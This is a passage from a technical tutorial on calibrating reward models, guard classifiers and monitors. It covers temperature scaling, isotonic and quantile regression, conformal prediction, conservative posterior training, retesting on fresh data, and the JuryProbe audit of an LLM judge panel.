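|---|---|
| Probabilities too extreme at both ends of the scale | Divide the log-odds by a constant (temperature scaling) |
| Probabilities wrong by amounts that vary along the scale | Replace each score with the frequency observed near it (isotonic regression) |
| The same score means different things for different inputs | Retrain the output on the input as well as the score (quantile regression is one way) |
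| Intervals of the wrong width | Set the width from errors on new cases (conformal prediction) |
| Posteriors too narrow after fitting | Train for wider ones, or average several models |
| Harm more or less common than in the benchmark | Correct for the base rate |
| Relevant information missing from the scores | Better data or a better model, since no correction of the scores can help |

### Temperature scaling and isotonic regression

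Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by a number T before converting them to a probability. For a Bradley-Terry reward model, the log-odds are the reward margin. With T = 2, a margin of 1.4 becomes 0.7, and the preference probability falls from 80% to 67%. The developer chooses the T that minimizes the Brier score or a similar loss on labelled cases.

Multiplying the log-odds by a single number can't correct the guard from earlier, whose scores of 0.9 and 0.1 should have been 0.7 and 0.075. Platt scaling also subtracts a second number, and multiplying that guard's log-odds by 0.76 and then subtracting 0.83 gives almost exactly the right values. For preferences, the subtracted number should be zero, because otherwise the probabilities that a rater prefers A to B and B to A would no longer add up to 100%.

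Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower probability. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) presents it as a form of binning in which the data determine the edges of the bins. Suppose a guard gives scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.95 to 100 prompts each, and 5, 20, 15, 50 and 70 of those prompts, respectively, are harmful. The harmful share falls from 20% at a score of 0.4 to 15% at 0.6, so the method merges those two groups and assigns both a probability of 17.5%. Scores of 0.2, 0.8 and 0.95 become 5%, 50% and 70%.

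This flexibility requires more data. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* relies on a guarantee that holds for any score, however poor, when the labels are yes or no. The guaranteed limit on calibration error shrinks roughly with the sixth root of the number of cases, so halving it requires about 64 times as many cases. In practice, the error can shrink much faster. Merging also creates ties, which can leave a monitor without a usable threshold, so the developer should keep the original scores for ranking.

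Both methods give every case with the same score the same correction. Roitman points out that the same reward may imply different probabilities of quality for a coding question and a piece of creative writing, and that a correction goes out of date as reinforcement learning changes the responses. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found a similar limit in satellite image classifiers. A temperature fitted on clean images left calibration error on corrupted images essentially unchanged, and it increased the expected calibration error (ECE) under heavy simulated cloud.

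### Quantile regression

Park and colleagues compared these corrections with retraining part of the process reward model. Temperature scaling, isotonic regression and histogram binning (which uses fixed bins) often helped with a weak solver such as Llama-3.2-1B, whose chances of success the reward model overestimated almost everywhere. The same corrections typically failed on the harder AIME problems. If partial solutions with a score of 0.9 succeed 80% of the time on familiar problems but 10% of the time on hard ones, no correction that uses only the score can be right for both.

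Their alternative replaces the model's single output with three, which predict the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles of the chance of success. The quantile loss described earlier penalizes overestimating the 10% quantile nine times as much as underestimating it by the same amount, so the loss is lowest when the truth falls below the prediction a tenth of the time. Training also adjusts small adapters inside the reward model, which lets the correction depend on the question and the step. The training data came from 500 MATH problems.

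Ma and colleagues later tested a simpler version, with 11 quantiles, that trains a single linear layer on the reward model's existing internal representation. The table gives the average ECE over the same six solvers.

| Version | MATH500, before → after | AIME, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues, with adapters | 0.17 → 0.11 | 0.38 → 0.07 |
| Ma and colleagues, linear layer only | 0.28 → 0.16 | 0.66 → 0.48 |

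Quantile regression helped in both, but the large improvement on AIME didn't carry over to the simpler version. The adapters are a plausible reason, though the two groups' starting errors also differ.

Even the 0.07 is less impressive than it looks. Llama-3.2-1B solves 0.4% of AIME problems per attempt, and its ECE after the correction was 0.004, about what always predicting zero would give. Park and colleagues also report a version of ECE that weights every bin equally, however few cases it holds, and its average on AIME fell only from 0.41 to 0.23. The few partial solutions that still scored high must therefore have had scores far from their true chances of success.

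All these errors are for the median prediction. They don't show whether the true chance exceeds the 10% quantile 90% of the time, which matters more here because Park and colleagues use that quantile to decide how many solutions to sample. On MATH500, their method used 31% of the maximum 64 samples for R1-Qwen-7B and answered 85.7% of questions correctly, compared with 86.4% when it always used 64. On AIME, it used 91% to 100% of the maximum, so it saved few samples.

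### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses a model's errors on new cases to set the width of its intervals. Suppose a reward model predicts margins, and the developer has 99 new pairs with known true margins. For a 90% interval:

1. Leave the reward model unchanged and predict the margin for each of the 99 pairs.
2. Compute the absolute difference between each prediction and the true margin.
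3. Sort the 99 errors and take the 90th smallest, for example 1.2.
4. For any new pair, report the predicted margin plus or minus 1.2.

A predicted margin of 1.4 then gives an interval from 0.2 to 2.6, or a preference probability between 55% and 93%.

The guarantee follows from the same argument about ranks as simulation-based calibration (SBC). The new pair's error brings the total to 100, and if the new pair is like the others, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. Leaving ties aside, it therefore has exactly a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, for any model and any distribution of errors. With n cases, the rule is to take the error in position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up, which requires at least nine cases.

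The 90% is an average over new cases and over possible sets of 99 calibration pairs. Long-run coverage varies from set to set with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, so about one developer in 20 will end up below 85%. With 999 pairs, the standard deviation is 1 point. The guarantee can also hold even if a single half-width covers 81% of coding pairs and 99% of conversational ones. A developer who needs 90% for each group can calibrate each one separately. The developer can also divide each error by the model's reported standard deviation before sorting, which makes the intervals wider where the model is less certain.

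A coverage test measures how often a model's own intervals contain the truth. If the model fails, conformal prediction can construct new intervals that have the right average coverage, even if the model is useless. In the toy model of a reward margin, a program that always predicts zero would get intervals with a half-width of about 1.64, while one that uses the reading properly would get 1.16. Both have 90% coverage, so the developer has to compare widths to see which is better.

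### When the calibration cases are unlike the new ones

The guarantee requires the calibration and test cases to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Last month's traffic may not be exchangeable with today's. Hundreds of partial solutions to the same few questions are not exchangeable with a partial solution to a new question, so the developer should use only one partial solution per question.

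Best-of-n selection also breaks exchangeability. In the earlier example of choosing the best of 16 responses, calibrating on random responses gives the plain interval, which has a half-width of about 1.64 and covers the winners only 69% of the time. The developer can fix this by running the same selection on each calibration prompt and using only the winners' errors, which raises the half-width to about 2.3. But the winners' scores are too high by 1.25 on average, so much of that interval lies above any plausible reward. Subtracting 1.25 from each score first reduces the half-width to about 1.3.

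Reweighting the calibration cases can help when the inputs have changed. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), which examines corrections for language models used as judges, notes that this works only if the labels depend on the inputs as before and the old data include every kind of input that now occurs. A new type of attack violates the second condition.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* uses conformal prediction to turn a reward model's predicted quantiles into intervals. Besides the result for unlimited data described earlier, the paper proves that average coverage is at least the stated level for any number of exchangeable calibration cases. Park and colleagues use a one-sided version that lowers the 10% quantile by a margin set from past errors. If the resulting bound holds for 90% of cases and the program samples enough solutions for a 99% chance of success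 at that bound, the probability that at least one solution is correct is at least 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89%. This assumes no limit on the number of samples. Choosing the correct solution also requires a reward model that can recognise it.

### CANVI and simulated calibration cases

In simulation-based inference, the developer can simulate as many calibration cases as the computing budget allows. *Variational Inference with Coverage Guarantees in Simulation-Based Inference* (Patel, McNamara and colleagues, 2024) uses this in a method called CANVI. Instead of an absolute error, CANVI computes a score equal to 1 divided by the reported posterior density at the true value, which is large when the true value is implausible under the posterior. The region for new data contains every value whose score is at or below the calibrated threshold.

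They write that an exact posterior would give the highest-density region for every dataset, but this is true only if the same density threshold is right for all of them. Suppose half of the exact posteriors are normal with a standard deviation of 0.5 and half are normal with a standard deviation of 1. A single threshold that gives 90% coverage overall covers the true value in 94% of the first group and 86% of the second. The developer can avoid this by replacing the density with the share of posterior draws with a higher density than the true value, which is the quantity used to compute highest-density coverage.

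CANVI also chooses between several approximate posteriors by comparing the size of their regions. Because this choice depends on the calibration data, those data are no longer exchangeable with new cases, so Patel and colleagues recalibrate the chosen posterior on a second simulated set. Anyone who compares several reward models and keeps the one with the narrowest intervals needs a second calibration set for the same reason.

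For a Bayesian last layer, 99 simulated calibration cases would take 99 refits at 3 minutes each, or about five CPU-hours. The guarantee would apply only to simulated raters.

### Training for conservative posteriors

Balanced estimation is one method for making posteriors wider during training. It uses a classifier that distinguishes genuine pairs of parameters and data from shuffled ones. If the classifier is exact, the average probability it assigns to "genuine" over the genuine pairs and the average over the shuffled pairs add up to 1. If these averages are 0.85 and 0.25, the sum is 1.10, and training adds a penalty of λ × 0.10², where λ sets the penalty's strength. The penalty tends to make the posterior more conservative by pulling it towards the prior.

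*Balancing Simulation-based Inference for Conservative Posteriors* (Delaunoy, Miller and colleagues, 2023) extended this to networks that output a posterior density directly. The balanced versions were usually conservative, but on one benchmark, Two Moons, every algorithm stayed overconfident. The condition was also hard to satisfy for some networks when simulations were few. With many simulations, the posteriors seemed to lose no information. The loss of density at the true values, described earlier, matters mainly when simulations are few. For that situation, Delaunoy proposed Bayesian neural networks and found that they reduced overconfidence without a penalty.

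In *Calibrating Neural Simulation-Based Inference with Differentiable Coverage Probability*, Falkiewicz, Takeishi and colleagues (2023) add a penalty for poor coverage to the training loss. For each case in a training batch, they compute the share of posterior draws with a lower density than the true value. They then sort these shares and compare them with evenly spaced numbers. For example, shares of 0.10, 0.15, 0.30, 0.55 and 0.90 should be near 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. The average squared difference is 0.047, and the shares are too low because the posteriors are too narrow. The ordinary training loss is still needed because a posterior equal to the prior would also satisfy the penalty. On six benchmarks, the method matched or improved on earlier methods in coverage and in the density at the true value.

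Averaging the distributions of several models needs no new loss function. If five models each report a standard deviation of 0.35, and their means have a standard deviation of 0.5, the averaged distribution has a standard deviation of √(0.35² + 0.5²), or 0.61. If the models agree, averaging changes nothing, however wrong they are. Averaging wasn't always enough in the tests by Hermans and colleagues, and Patel and colleagues object that it multiplies the amount of computation without giving a guarantee.

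No published study appears to have tried balanced estimation or a coverage penalty on a reward model. The closest method is the Bayesian process reward model in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, which multiplies each ensemble member's weight by exp(−r/β), where r is the chance of success that the member predicts. With β = 0.4 and equal starting weights, predictions of 0.9 and 0.5 combine to 0.61 instead of 0.70. This lowers the estimate without widening an interval. The paper proposes it to correct the overestimates that a weaker solver causes, but the combined estimate cannot fall below the lowest member's prediction, and even that may be too high because all the members learned from the same stronger solver.

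### Retesting on fresh data

The cases used to fit a correction can't show whether it worked. Isotonic regression has an ECE of zero on the data it was fitted to if each distinct output has its own bin, because every output is the observed frequency for its group. Conformal intervals contain the truth for at least 90 of their 99 calibration cases by construction. The developer needs separate data for the retest, split by prompt so that responses to the same question don't appear in both the fitting and retest sets.

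The retest should use the same quantities, levels and subject groups as the failed test, with the tolerance fixed in advance. If training included a coverage penalty, the developer should add a quantity that the penalty didn't use, such as the likelihood. Each further attempt needs new data, and the chance of passing at least once by luck grows with the number of attempts. If the tolerance is 85% to 95%, a model with a true coverage of exactly 85% passes about 5% of the time, so it has about a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten independent attempts.

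The developer should also check that the model can still tell good responses from bad ones. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* ranks the Brier score and log loss above ECE for this reason. Comparing AUC and the average interval width before and after the correction also helps. Park and colleagues found that the process reward model ReasonEval was fairly well calibrated from the start but bad at choosing answers. When it picked one of 64 solutions by R1-Qwen-7B to each MATH500 problem, 63% of its picks were correct, compared with 76% for a single attempt. Their program uses the corrected score to decide how many solutions to sample and the original score to rank them, so the correction can't damage the ranking.

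A pass applies to the system as tested. The developer should repeat the audit after any change to:

- the reward model, guard or monitor, including its prompt
- the language model whose outputs it scores, or that model's sampling settings
- the strength of selection, for example from best-of-16 to best-of-64
- the traffic, such as a new language, product or type of attack

Reinforcement learning changes the second item continuously, so a training run needs audits at fixed intervals. Slow changes in traffic also require scheduled audits, because no specific event signals them.

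### What a new audit caught in JuryProbe

*JuryProbe* (Zhou and Lin, 2026) tested how well a new labelled audit detects such a change. The system is a panel of three small language models that judge whether a claim is true without looking anything up. The danger is that all three accept the same false claim. JuryProbe flags the panel if the judges miss the same known false claims much more often than chance would explain. The judges in a flagged panel must then check every claim the panel accepts against a trusted reference.

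JuryProbe was first calibrated on false claims that contradict themselves. The panel accepted only 1.3% of these, and JuryProbe raised no flag in any of ten random splits of the data. New audits of three sizes then used harder false claims in place of some or all of the original ones.

| New false claims | Share of all false claims | False claims accepted without a new audit | Flags in 10 audits of 25, 50 and 95 false claims |
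|---|---|---|---|
| Altered numbers | 10% | 5.4% | 2, 7, 9 |
| Altered numbers | 100% | 42.9% | 8, 10, 10 |
| Altered names | 10% | 2.1% | 0, 1, 3 |
| Altered names | 100% | 11.1% | 3, 6, 10 |
| Scientific claims | 10% | 3.3% | 2, 2, 4 |
| Scientific claims | 100% | 19.8% | 4, 6, 10 |

Without a new audit, the panel would have kept its original clearance while accepting up to 43% of false claims. The largest audit caught every complete change but often missed changes that affected only a tenth of the false claims. Zhou and Lin recommend repeating labelled audits periodically and do not guarantee that an unflagged panel is safe.

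Counting mistakes directly would be better for a small audit. Suppose the audit raises an alarm when the panel accepts at least two of 25 false claims. At the original error rate of 1.3%, this rule gives a false alarm about 4% of the time. At the 11.1% rate for altered names, it detects the change about 78% of the time if the mistakes are independent, whereas JuryProbe's rule detected it in three audits out of ten.
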